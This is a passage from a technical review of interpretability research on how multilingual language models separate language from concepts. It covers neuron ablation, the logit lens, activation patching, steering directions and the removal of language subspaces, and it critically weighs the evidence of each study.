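The neurons with negative averages mattered for steering. To make the model continue an English text in another language, the team set its English neurons to their average on other languages and the new language's neurons to their average on that language. The output was in the new language 1% of the time with LAPE's 61 English neurons, and 76% of the time with 68 English neurons that had negative averages on English text. When the team steered from another language into English, the output was in English 97% of the time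 with LAPE's neurons and 43% with the same 68 neurons. The model evidently uses partly different neurons to switch into English and out of it.

### Neurons for languages, but not for subjects

The clearest comparison between language and knowledge comes from *Decodable But Not Detachable*, in which Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to languages and to academic subjects. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The first experiment covered four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The second covered exam questions in four groups of subjects: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The procedure had four steps:

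1. They recorded the average size of each neuron's activation on each kind of text, ignoring its sign.
2. They divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's selectivity. For example, averages of 0.2 for English, 0.1 for code, 0.1 for Spanish and 1.2 for Chinese give a selectivity of 1.2 / 1.6, or 75%, for Chinese. A neuron with no preference would score 25% for each.
3. For each kind of text, they set the 2% of neurons with the highest selectivity to zero. In Mistral, this was 9,175 neurons.
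4. They measured the NLL on all four kinds of text and subtracted the NLL with the same number of random neurons set to zero.

The result is a damage matrix, a grid with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each kind of text:

damage(a, b) = NLL on b without a's neurons − NLL on b without random neurons

If every language has its own neurons, the numbers on the diagonal, where a and b are the same, should be large and the rest close to zero. That is what Armstrong and colleagues found:

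| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons above 60% selectivity for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Neurons above 60% selectivity for a subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean damage to the same kind of text (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Mean damage to other kinds of text (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

The largest effect was in Mistral, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the NLL on Chinese by 8.58 nats and on English by 0.013. Removing only 0.5% of neurons, or 2,293, still raised the NLL on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

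For subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models reached 60%, and 99% were below 39%. A probe could still identify the subject of a question with more than 85% accuracy, even though the information did not have its own set of neurons. Removing the most selective neurons for a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy on other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. In every model, the drop for the targeted subject was at most 2.4 times the drop for the others. These results, which Armstrong and colleagues call flat, look more like a weak preference.

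The small overlap between languages' neuron sets, which Armstrong and colleagues take as a sign of separation, is weak evidence for it. No two languages' sets had more than 0.3% of their combined neurons in common, but two random sets of this size would share about 1%, and the method makes overlap unlikely because a neuron's four selectivity scores must add up to 100%. The sets for most pairs of subjects hardly overlapped either. The 2% sets must also include many neurons below the 60% threshold, since only about 1% of neurons pass it for all four kinds of text together. The random control was a single draw, so switching off those neurons may have been unusually harmful or harmless.

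The language and subject results also aren't fully comparable, because the language experiment measured how well the models predicted text, while the subject experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which cannot fall much below guessing. The difference in selectivity avoids this problem because it does not depend on either test.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese repeatedly updates some neurons and mostly leaves the neurons used for English alone. Questions about biology and physics share English grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on them updates the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not train any models on different data to test it.

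### The exceptions in mathematics

If language-specific neurons handled only language, removing them should not affect a model's reasoning in other languages. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with 150 English-language school maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the difference from the random control in brackets.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
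|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 (+1.3) | 16.0 (−13.3) | 32.0 (−2.0) |
| Code | 18.7 (−17.3) | 5.3 (−24.0) | 18.0 (−16.0) |
| Spanish | 32.0 (−4.0) | 29.3 (0.0) | 30.7 (−3.3) |
| Chinese | 34.7 (−1.3) | 19.3 (−10.0) | 34.7 (+0.7) |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points in every model, although the problems contain no code. Equations and step-by-step calculations resemble code, so the same neurons may well process both.

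The paper's abstract mentions this loss and describes removing Spanish or Chinese neurons as no worse than random. But the table shows that in Llama, removing the Chinese neurons lowered performance by 10.0 points and removing the English ones lowered it by 13.3, which the abstract does not mention.

With 150 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 5. Removing Llama's Chinese neurons lowers its score by about two standard errors, which could be chance in a table with twelve comparisons. Removing its English neurons lowers the score by nearly three, and the losses from removing code neurons are larger still.

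The random control adds more noise. Removing random neurons changed accuracy by +5.3 points in Qwen, −8.0 in Llama and −6.7 in Mistral. Compared with the undamaged models rather than the random control, removing code neurons lowered accuracy by 12.0, 32.0 and 22.7 points, respectively. Armstrong and colleagues say that the high random score in Qwen makes their estimates for that model conservative, but it makes the loss from removing code neurons look larger.

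They suggest, without measuring it, that Llama's Chinese training data contained more mathematics than that of the other two models, so its Chinese neurons learned some mathematics as well. This explanation also fits poorly with the result for Qwen. Alibaba trained Qwen largely on English and Chinese, yet its Chinese neurons hardly mattered for mathematics.

### Language or script?

Neurons that activate more strongly on Chinese text might be responding to the language or only to its characters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet, which turns 法国的首都是 into something like "Fǎguó de shǒudū shì". The words and grammar stay the same, but the tokens change.

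They used LAPE to find the neurons for the original and the rewritten text separately, in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The two sets usually shared less than 30% of their combined neurons. The neurons for rewritten text also barely overlapped with those for English, so the models did not treat the Latin alphabet as a sign of English. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the neurons much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the neurons for normal and shuffled text was often above 70%. The larger models could still translate the rewritten text reasonably well, so they probably did not simply fail to recognise it.

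Many "language-specific" neurons therefore seem to respond more to a text's written form than to its language or grammar. This supports the part of Armstrong and colleagues' explanation about tokens.

Verma and colleagues also found that a fall in NLL can be misleading. When they replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi written in its own script with those neurons' average activations on English text, perplexity (e raised to the power of the NLL) dropped to 31% of its original value in Llama-3.2-1B. But the model had started writing fluent English rather than improving at Hindi.

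### Weights that every language needs

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for shared and language-specific weights rather than neurons. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on novels in English, Chinese and French, one language at a time. They calculated a weight's importance for each language by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients, which measure how strongly training pushed it to change. The 1% of weights with the highest total importance across the three languages formed the "core". For each language, they also selected the 1% of weights whose importance for that language was highest relative to the other two.

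Setting the core weights to zero in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, a rise of 13 nats in loss. This made the model worse at predicting the text than uniform guessing among the tokens in its vocabulary. Removing weights specific to one language left the model's representations of English, Chinese and French in separate clusters.

The main measure was how well the models' activations predicted brain activity in fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%. Removing the weights for one language mostly affected predictions for native speakers of that language, although removing English or French weights affected predictions for both English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

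The experiment shows that a small set of weights matters for all three languages, but not what those weights do. Removing the most important weights from a network is likely to break it, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker brain predictions may reflect this general damage. They did not test the damaged models on tasks such as answering questions, so the experiment cannot distinguish a core that stores facts from one that does something more basic, such as keeping activations in a normal range.

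### Language identity at every depth

LAPE found few language-specific neurons in the middle layers, which many researchers take as evidence that those layers work independently of language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that language-specific features are represented in every layer. They averaged Llama 3.2 1B's activations over each sentence and trained a classifier on them for each of the 16 layers to identify about 200 languages. On a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, the classifiers averaged 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer.

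They also compared Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to those for the other two. Some sentences are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers, these sentences lay between the two languages. They began to move towards Spanish in the fourth layer, but the share closest to the average for Portuguese fell only from 85% in the first layer to 77% in the eighth. By the last layer, none were closest to Portuguese.

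These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, because a signal that the early layers write to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The language of a text can therefore be decodable in the middle layers even if few neurons there respond to it. Martins and Dunn did not ablate anything, so their results do not show whether the middle layers use the signal. They studied only one small model.

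### What ablation shows about the third premise

The third premise makes two claims, and the evidence for the first is fairly good. Researchers can damage how a model handles one language and leave its text prediction and accuracy in unrelated languages almost unchanged. The best methods do this by switching off a few thousand neurons or fewer, and they include suitable random controls. The main exceptions are related languages, which share neurons, and code, which shares neurons with mathematics.

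But the model's English answers would also stay intact if its knowledge were compartmentalised, with Chinese facts stored in the Chinese neurons. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the damaged model retains the facts it could previously express only in Chinese. The small drop on Belebele, compared with the large rise in NLL, suggests that much of the ability to use a language survives. However, Belebele supplies a passage that contains the answer, so it tests reading rather than the recall of facts.

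The second claim is that researchers can change stored knowledge without altering the language-specific components. The most obvious test, switching off a subject's neurons, is difficult because Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons dedicated to broad subjects. Individual facts may be easier to isolate. Elhelo and colleagues found sets of components whose removal affected mainly one fact in one question format, but they tested only English. To complete the double dissociation, researchers would have to remove such a fact from every language at once without harming the model's fluency.

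## Concepts shared between languages in the middle layers

Switching off language-specific neurons shows what a model needs for one language, but not whether the rest of the network represents a concept such as France the same way for a Chinese question as for an English one. If the model does share concepts between languages, it most likely does so in the middle layers, where Tang and colleagues found few language-specific neurons.

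### The logit lens

In an ordinary run, only the last layer's residual stream reaches the unembedding matrix. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to the stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here h is the stream after layer ℓ, norm is the final rescaling step, and U is the unembedding matrix. The result is roughly the prediction the network would make if it stopped at layer ℓ.

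Suppose a model has to translate the French word "fleur" (flower) into Chinese. The right answer is 花. After layer 20, the logits might be 3 for "flower", 1 for 花 and 0 for "fleur". If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the lens gives "flower" a probability of 84% and 花 11%. If the logits after the last layer are 1 for "flower", 4 for 花 and 0 for "fleur", the probability of 花 is 94%.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 simple prompts with one-word answers, such as translations and fill-in-the-blank questions. Even when neither the question nor the answer was in English, the middle layers often decoded to the English word for the answer, and only the last layers decoded to the word in the correct language.

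### English words, or concepts near English words?

One reading is that the model translates the question into English and works with English words, as the dominant-language account holds. The other is that the middle layers use concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others, because English dominated the training data. The lens can't distinguish between these readings because it maps every vector to tokens from the vocabulary.

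In a simple example of the second reading, the stream has two numbers. The first represents the meaning "flower" and the second a slight lean towards English. The concept is (3, 1), and the unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0.5) for "flower" and (1, −0.5) for 花. The logits are then 3.5 and 2.5, so the lens gives "flower" 73% and 花 27%. Most of the vector is meaning that the two words share, but the small lean towards English is enough to put "flower" first.

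Wendler and colleagues favoured the second reading. Schut, Gal and Farquhar found more support for the first in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (2025). When models wrote in other languages, words that carry meaning tended to pass through an English form in the middle layers, while grammatical words often did not. Steering a model's output also worked better with vectors computed from English text, even when the input and output were in another language. The steering result fits both readings, however, because a model with far more English training data may yield cleaner vectors from English.

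Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the second reading in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. The title refers to a theory that one hub in the brain links meanings from different senses. The paper found that inputs with the same meaning had similar representations in the middle layers, and that the logit lens decoded these representations into the model's dominant training language. It found the same for arithmetic, computer code and images, where a literal translation into English seems less natural. Changing the shared representation through one kind of input predictably changed the output for another, so the later layers use that representation.

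*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation, reports two more tests. In French, most adjectives follow the noun, so "red apple" is "pomme rouge". When Llama 3 8B translated this phrase from German into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red" as the next word. A model that first wrote the phrase in English would have started with "red". The second test used mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages, and found no English in its middle layers.

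These results suggest that models trained mostly on English use shared concepts that lie near English words. The ablations in the previous section also support this, since removing the neurons for one language did little damage on average to text in the others. But the next experiments show that the closeness to English sometimes affects the output.

### Swapping the concept and the language separately

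The logit lens only observes a model's activations, whereas activation patching changes them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the output language. In the source prompt, the model might have to translate the German word for "lemon" into Italian, and in the target prompt, the French word for "book" into Chinese. They replaced the target prompt's residual stream at the last token with the source prompt's, one layer at a time, and recorded which answer the model gave.

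Four answers are possible, and each identifies what the patch carried:

| Answer | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| "Book" in Chinese | Nothing that affects the answer |
| "Book" in Italian | The output language only |
| "Lemon" in Chinese | The concept only |
| "Lemon" in Italian | Both |

Dumas and colleagues found an intermediate range of layers where patching the last token changed only the language of the answer. If the model held concept and language as one unit, moving the patch up through the layers would switch the answer straight from the first row to the last. When they instead patched the word to be translated, they could change the concept without changing the language. Replacing the state for a concept with its average over several languages also improved translation.

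In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging test to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on European languages. For example, they averaged the states for "mill" from prompts that translated it from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They then took a prompt that asked for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt" and patched the average in at the last token of the Estonian word. If the languages share a representation of "mill", the model should answer "moulin", the French word for "mill". If each language had its own representation, the average would be a mixture that later layers could not use.

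They did this for 256 pairs of nouns, with 30 to 56 language pairs in each average and English, Russian or Chinese as the output language. For most language pairs, the model produced the new concept in the requested language at least as often as when it translated that concept normally.

If the model pivoted through English, it would also produce "moulin", because the patched state could be the English word "mill", which later layers then translate. In a control condition, Körner and colleagues took the states from prompts that only copied English words, which should be the best possible source if the shared space is English. These states worked best at first when the output was English. For Chinese and Russian output, they were no better than averages that left English out, and sometimes worse.

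Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the apparent improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the ordinary run translated it as "avocado", while the patched run gave "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only one. The experiment also covers only single nouns, so it can't show that whole facts are in the shared space.

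### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku a slightly harder task, completing "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of more interpretable features, and traced which features led to the answer.

In all three languages, the same features represented "small" and the operation of finding an opposite, and these led to shared features for "large". Separate features represented the language of the prompt and helped select "large", "grand" or 大. The team could change each part on its own. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model answer with a word like "little", in the right language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced words for "cold".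 Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

English still had an advantage. The shared features for "large" raised the logit of the English word directly, while the French and Chinese words depended more on the language-specific features. This resembles the lean in the two-number example. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, so sharing may increase with scale.

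These circuits give a more complete account than the patching experiments because they separate the operation, the concept and the language. The main weakness is that the substitute model only approximates the real one, and the team reported satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Facts that change language in the last layers

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied knowledge of the world, such as the names of capitals, rather than knowledge of words, such as opposites. They tested LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's. The researchers measured consistency as the overlap between the facts that a model answered correctly in two languages. LLaMA2's consistency was 89% for English and Spanish, but only 62%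 for English and Chinese.

One study used the logit lens to track how the correct answer ranked in the vocabulary, both in English and in the language of the question. In LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, both answers rose sharply in the ranking from layer 12. At layer 28, the English answer began to fall while the answer in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the sharp rise began at layer 15 and the divergence at layer 19.

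Next, they compared the model's states at the end of the same question in two languages. The cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, even for English and Arabic. To find out what this similarity reflected, they also compared questions with different content:

- For unrelated questions, such as Canada's capital in one language and Spain's official language in another, similarity dropped from around layer 9, when the model represents the type of question.
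- For the same type of question about different countries, it dropped from layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, when the model finds the answer.
- For the same question, it stayed high until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, when the model turns the answer into a word.

The comparisons matter because the raw figure of 0.8 is partly an artefact. Every prompt ended with "The answer is:" in its own language, and LLaMA2 uses the same colon token for most languages, so the early similarity is high regardless of the question.

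Some wrong answers appear to arise in the last stage. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered 多伦多 (Toronto). Wang and colleagues developed a shortcut that bypasses the computations in the final layers, and it improved both accuracy and consistency between languages. The separable world-model hypothesis would predict this if the knowledge store were correct and the part that produces Chinese text were faulty. The shortcut gives this explanation some causal support, although the lens doesn't show that the answer in the middle layers came from a store common to both languages.

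Even when a model represents facts it already knows in a space shared between languages, new facts it learns in one language often transfer poorly to others, as a later section explains.

### Negation

In *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied negation, which languages express in very different ways. English puts "not" after the verb "is", French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Chinese often puts 不 before it. They tested six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

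For each language, they wrote 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two versions to get a negation direction:

d = average of (h for the negative sentence − h for the positive sentence)

Then they asked the model to translate new sentences and added a multiple of d to the stream at one layer, at every token of the sentence. Adding d should insert a negation into the translation, and subtracting it should remove one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the translation also stayed in the right language and kept the rest of the content.

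Applying a direction from one language to sentences in another added negation in 80.0% to 95.1% of cases and removed it in 79.7% to 94.7%, depending on the model. Random directions typically succeeded 0% of the time. The English directions from three of the models also worked at least 85% of the time in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find the directions.

The directions seem to encode negative meaning as well as the presence of a word like "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68.2% of these cases, for example by changing "unwilling" to "want".

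The directions were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities between languages from 0.48 to 0.82. Some transferred less well; for example, Llama 3.1's French direction removed negation from English sentences only 43% of the time. In most of the tests, the models translated into English, so the results are stronger evidence about how the models read negation in different languages than about how they write it.

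### Concepts that come from a picture

If a concept comes from a picture, the prompt contains no word for it that the model could translate. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed coloured shapes to Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text, and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese.

They had already found 32 attention heads, which they call gaze heads, that read the relevant part of the image. The combined output of these heads was nearly the same for one image in two languages (a cosine similarity of 0.95), and quite different for two images in one language (0.50). They then searched for heads that set the language of the answer, and found 16 in layers 19 to 35 of 36. Patching each group from a run with a different image and a different language gave a clean separation:

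| Heads patched | Shape changed | Language changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | 0.0% | 95.3% |

This is close to the double dissociation that the neuron experiments could not complete, but it separates language from what the model sees, not from facts in its weights. The result also depends on the task. When drawings of 16 objects replaced the four plain shapes, patching the gaze heads changed the object in only 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads, including some of the original gaze heads, that changed it in 86.1%. The gaze heads are listed among the components that appear in Qwen3-VL models of every size, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but the language heads are not, so the separation may be less clean in smaller models.

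The gaze heads' output always decoded to the English or Chinese name of the shape, even when the question was in German or French. English and Chinese are the main languages of Qwen's training data, which fits the idea that shared concepts lie near words from the dominant languages.

In another test, Gandikota and colleagues took the unembedding row for an English noun that was not in the picture and added it to the stream at layer 26. When the question was in another language, the model answered with that noun in the question's language 74.6% of the time. So the late layers can treat the direction of an English word as a concept to translate. In this model, at least, there is little difference between an English word and a concept that lies near one.

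Chinese answers depended less on the language heads. Setting the heads' output to zero made the model answer in English in 99.6% of German runs and 88.4% of French runs, but in none of the Chinese runs. Some other part of the network must also keep answers in Chinese.

### Which comes first, the language or the content?

Dumas and colleagues found that the model determines the output language at the last token before it determines the concept. *Separating Syntax from Language* adds word order as a third stage. In one example, Llama 3 8B had to translate "green car" from English into French, and the patch came from a run that translated "red chair" into Dutch. French puts the noun first here and Dutch puts the adjective first, so the next word shows which properties the patch carried:

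| Patched layer | Most likely next word | What now comes from the Dutch run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" (French, car) | Nothing |
| From 14 | "verte" (French, green) | Word order |
| From 17 | "groene" (Dutch, green) | Word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" (Dutch, red) | Everything |

The same order held in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. In the ninth, word order and language changed at the same layer. But the word-order stage is much weaker than the others. A patch that carried only word order raised the probability of the matching word by at most 0.10 on average, and by almost nothing in mGPT. In Llama 3, a single attention head in layer 14 produced most of this effect.

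Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, reached a different conclusion using whole sentences. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the good translation run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence. If both patches have the same effect, the state carries a general signal, such as which language to write in, but if only the patch from the same sentence helps, the state carries the sentence's content.

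Between layers 15 and 16 of Gemma-3-4B, the patched output began to resemble the English reference translation. Its overlap with the reference (scored from 0 to 100) rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the matching sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a different one. So the patch at layer 16 made the model write in English but transferred no measurable content.

Content appeared one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching from a run with the right answer gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a patch from a different question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Other languages took longer. A patch could turn Norwegian output into Swedish, or Ukrainian into Russian, only from about layer 24. The three stages came in the same order in two other models:

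| First layer with an effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English output | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between similar non-English languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default. The patches for that stage came from runs that were translating into English, so the signal could also be a request for English that the model handles early. Under both explanations, English differs from most other languages. The evidence for the last stage is weaker, because the patches switched the language in only 12% of cases for Norwegian and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. In Llama, the first two stages also overlapped.

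Both studies found that a signal for English comes before content, but they disagree about languages such as Dutch. Part of the difference is probably due to measurement, since *Separating Syntax from Language* looked only at the next word, while Qian and Scherrer identified the language of the whole output. After a patch changes the first word, the model can still read the original instruction and examples, which may pull the rest of the output back to the original language.

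### When shared concepts form

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found evidence that BLOOM-560M built a shared space from separate languages rather than starting with one. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they scored each MLP neuron separately in each language by how well its activation predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. They then compared the 500 highest-scoring neurons for the same concept in two languages.

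Early in training, the sets of neurons for different languages had little in common. By step 400,000, the sets for any two languages shared about a sixth of their neurons on average, compared with well under 1% for random sets. The overlap was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Over the same period, languages became harder to distinguish in the first layer but remained easy to distinguish in the last layers.

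They also set the "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text to their typical values and let the model write freely. At training step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes, mostly in Spanish. By step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons had come to represent the concept but not the language, and with nothing else to indicate a language, the model used the main one in its training data. When they used neurons found with Swahili text, the model never wrote in Swahili.

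Riemenschneider and Frank think that limited capacity forces a model to merge its separate representations. But Körner and colleagues repeated their own patching experiment on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM and found that shared concepts were present early and changed little. States averaged over several languages worked about as well as English states throughout training, so Körner and colleagues saw no sign of a long phase with separate concepts.

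The two findings may be compatible. Step 10,000 is 2.5% of the way to step 400,000. If EuroLLM's checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first would come after about 4% of training, too late to show a short early phase in which the model kept languages separate. The methods also differ, and two languages can use different neurons but still produce similar states in the residual stream.

### How much sharing depends on training

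The amount of sharing varies between languages and between models. In EuroLLM, patching helped most when the output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which roughly follows each language's share of the training data. The last 10% of EuroLLM's training included translations between many pairs of languages, not just to and from English. During that phase, the patched model more often produced the exact expected word, although the mix of other texts also changed.

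In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compared models on English and Mandarin, two distant languages. At each layer, they grouped similar activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and calculated what share of each sentence's tokens fell in each concept. To find the shared mass of an English sentence and its Mandarin translation, they took the smaller of the two shares for each concept and added these up. For example, if the English sentence has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the Mandarin one has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the shared mass is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

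Unrelated sentences also share some mass, because they have punctuation and common structures. Specht and colleagues therefore shuffled the Mandarin sentences and subtracted the result:

| Model | Translations | Shuffled sentences | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
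| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on training and is not universal. The GPT-2 result only weakly supports this, because a model trained almost entirely on English can't represent the meaning of a Mandarin sentence in any format. The difference between Llama and Qwen is more informative because both models handle Chinese, but Qwen's training data included much more of it, though they also differ in other ways, such as their tokenizers. Larger Qwen models did not share more than smaller ones, whereas the larger model in Anthropic's comparison did.

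The excess was also greatest in early layers, such as layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, rather than in the middle layers. This may be because the method compares all the tokens in a sentence, whereas most patching experiments examine the token just before an answer.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in their training data. The two results are consistent if a model needs enough text to learn a language, and the exact proportions matter less after that. The mix would then mainly determine which language's words the shared concepts lie near, and how reliably the model can turn those concepts into words in its weaker languages.

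## Finding and removing the directions that encode language

The patching experiments replaced a model's whole state at one token. If that state is the sum of a concept shared across languages and a smaller language-specific part, researchers should be able to subtract the language-specific part and keep the concept. Several teams have tried this, and they disagree about what it achieves.

### Estimating a language subspace

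A subspace consists of all the vectors that a few chosen directions can produce when combined in different amounts. Its rank is the number of directions. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, looked for a subspace that holds whatever varies with language. They used 7,500 competition maths problems in English, with machine translations into ten other languages, and did the following at each layer:

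1. They averaged the model's states at the last token of every problem in one language. This gave one mean vector per language. The problems are the same in every language, so differences between the means should mostly reflect language.
2. They split the means into a part common to all the languages and a part that varies.
3. They applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the part that varies, to find the directions that account for most of the variation. Eleven means can differ in at most ten directions, so the rank is at most ten.

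They then removed the subspace from a state h by projection:

h′ = h − λ U Uᵀh

The columns of U are the directions, and Uᵀh measures how far h extends along each one. Setting λ to 1 deletes the language part of h, 0.3 shrinks it by 30%, and a negative value amplifies it.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the mean state is (4, 2) for English problems and (4, −2) for Chinese ones. The means share (4, 0) and differ only along the direction (0, 1). One problem might produce the state (5, 2) in English and (5, −2) in Chinese. With λ = 1, both become (5, 0), so the model can no longer tell them apart. With λ = 0.3, they become (5, 1.4) and (5, −1.4).

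### Suppressing language to improve reasoning

Zhao and colleagues suspected that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning in the middle layers but help the model write in the right language in layers near the output. They therefore shrank these signals by up to 40% in the middle layers and amplified them by up to 40% in the upper layers, testing ten models in 11 languages.

On MGSM, the school maths problems, average accuracy rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 69.8% to 70.8%, and language fidelity rose from 79.8% to 84.4%. The same model's accuracy rose more on a test of common sense, from 68.1% to 74.0%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intervention raised accuracy on MGSM from 55.8% to 59.0%, while reinforcement learning on maths problems raised it to 60.3%.

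Stronger suppression usually raised accuracy further, but the models increasingly replied in English. In QwQ-32B, fidelity for Thai fell from about 90% to below 40% as accuracy rose by more than 10 points. States for other languages, even Chinese in a Qwen model, also moved towards those for English.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that language and reasoning are separate components that researchers can decouple at almost any depth. The evidence is weaker than this claim, because a move towards English also fits the dominant-language account and the gains are small. With 250 problems per language, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The team also searched for the values of λ that gave the best results. If the search used the same problems as the final scores, choosing the best of many settings could produce gains even if the intervention did nothing.

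### Testing whether a property has gone

The method belongs to a line of research on concept erasure, which removes a property from a network's activations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe for the property, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what remains until the probes fail. On word vectors, INLP cut a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test whether a model relies on a property, and removed the same number of random directions as a control. In BERT, a probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words.

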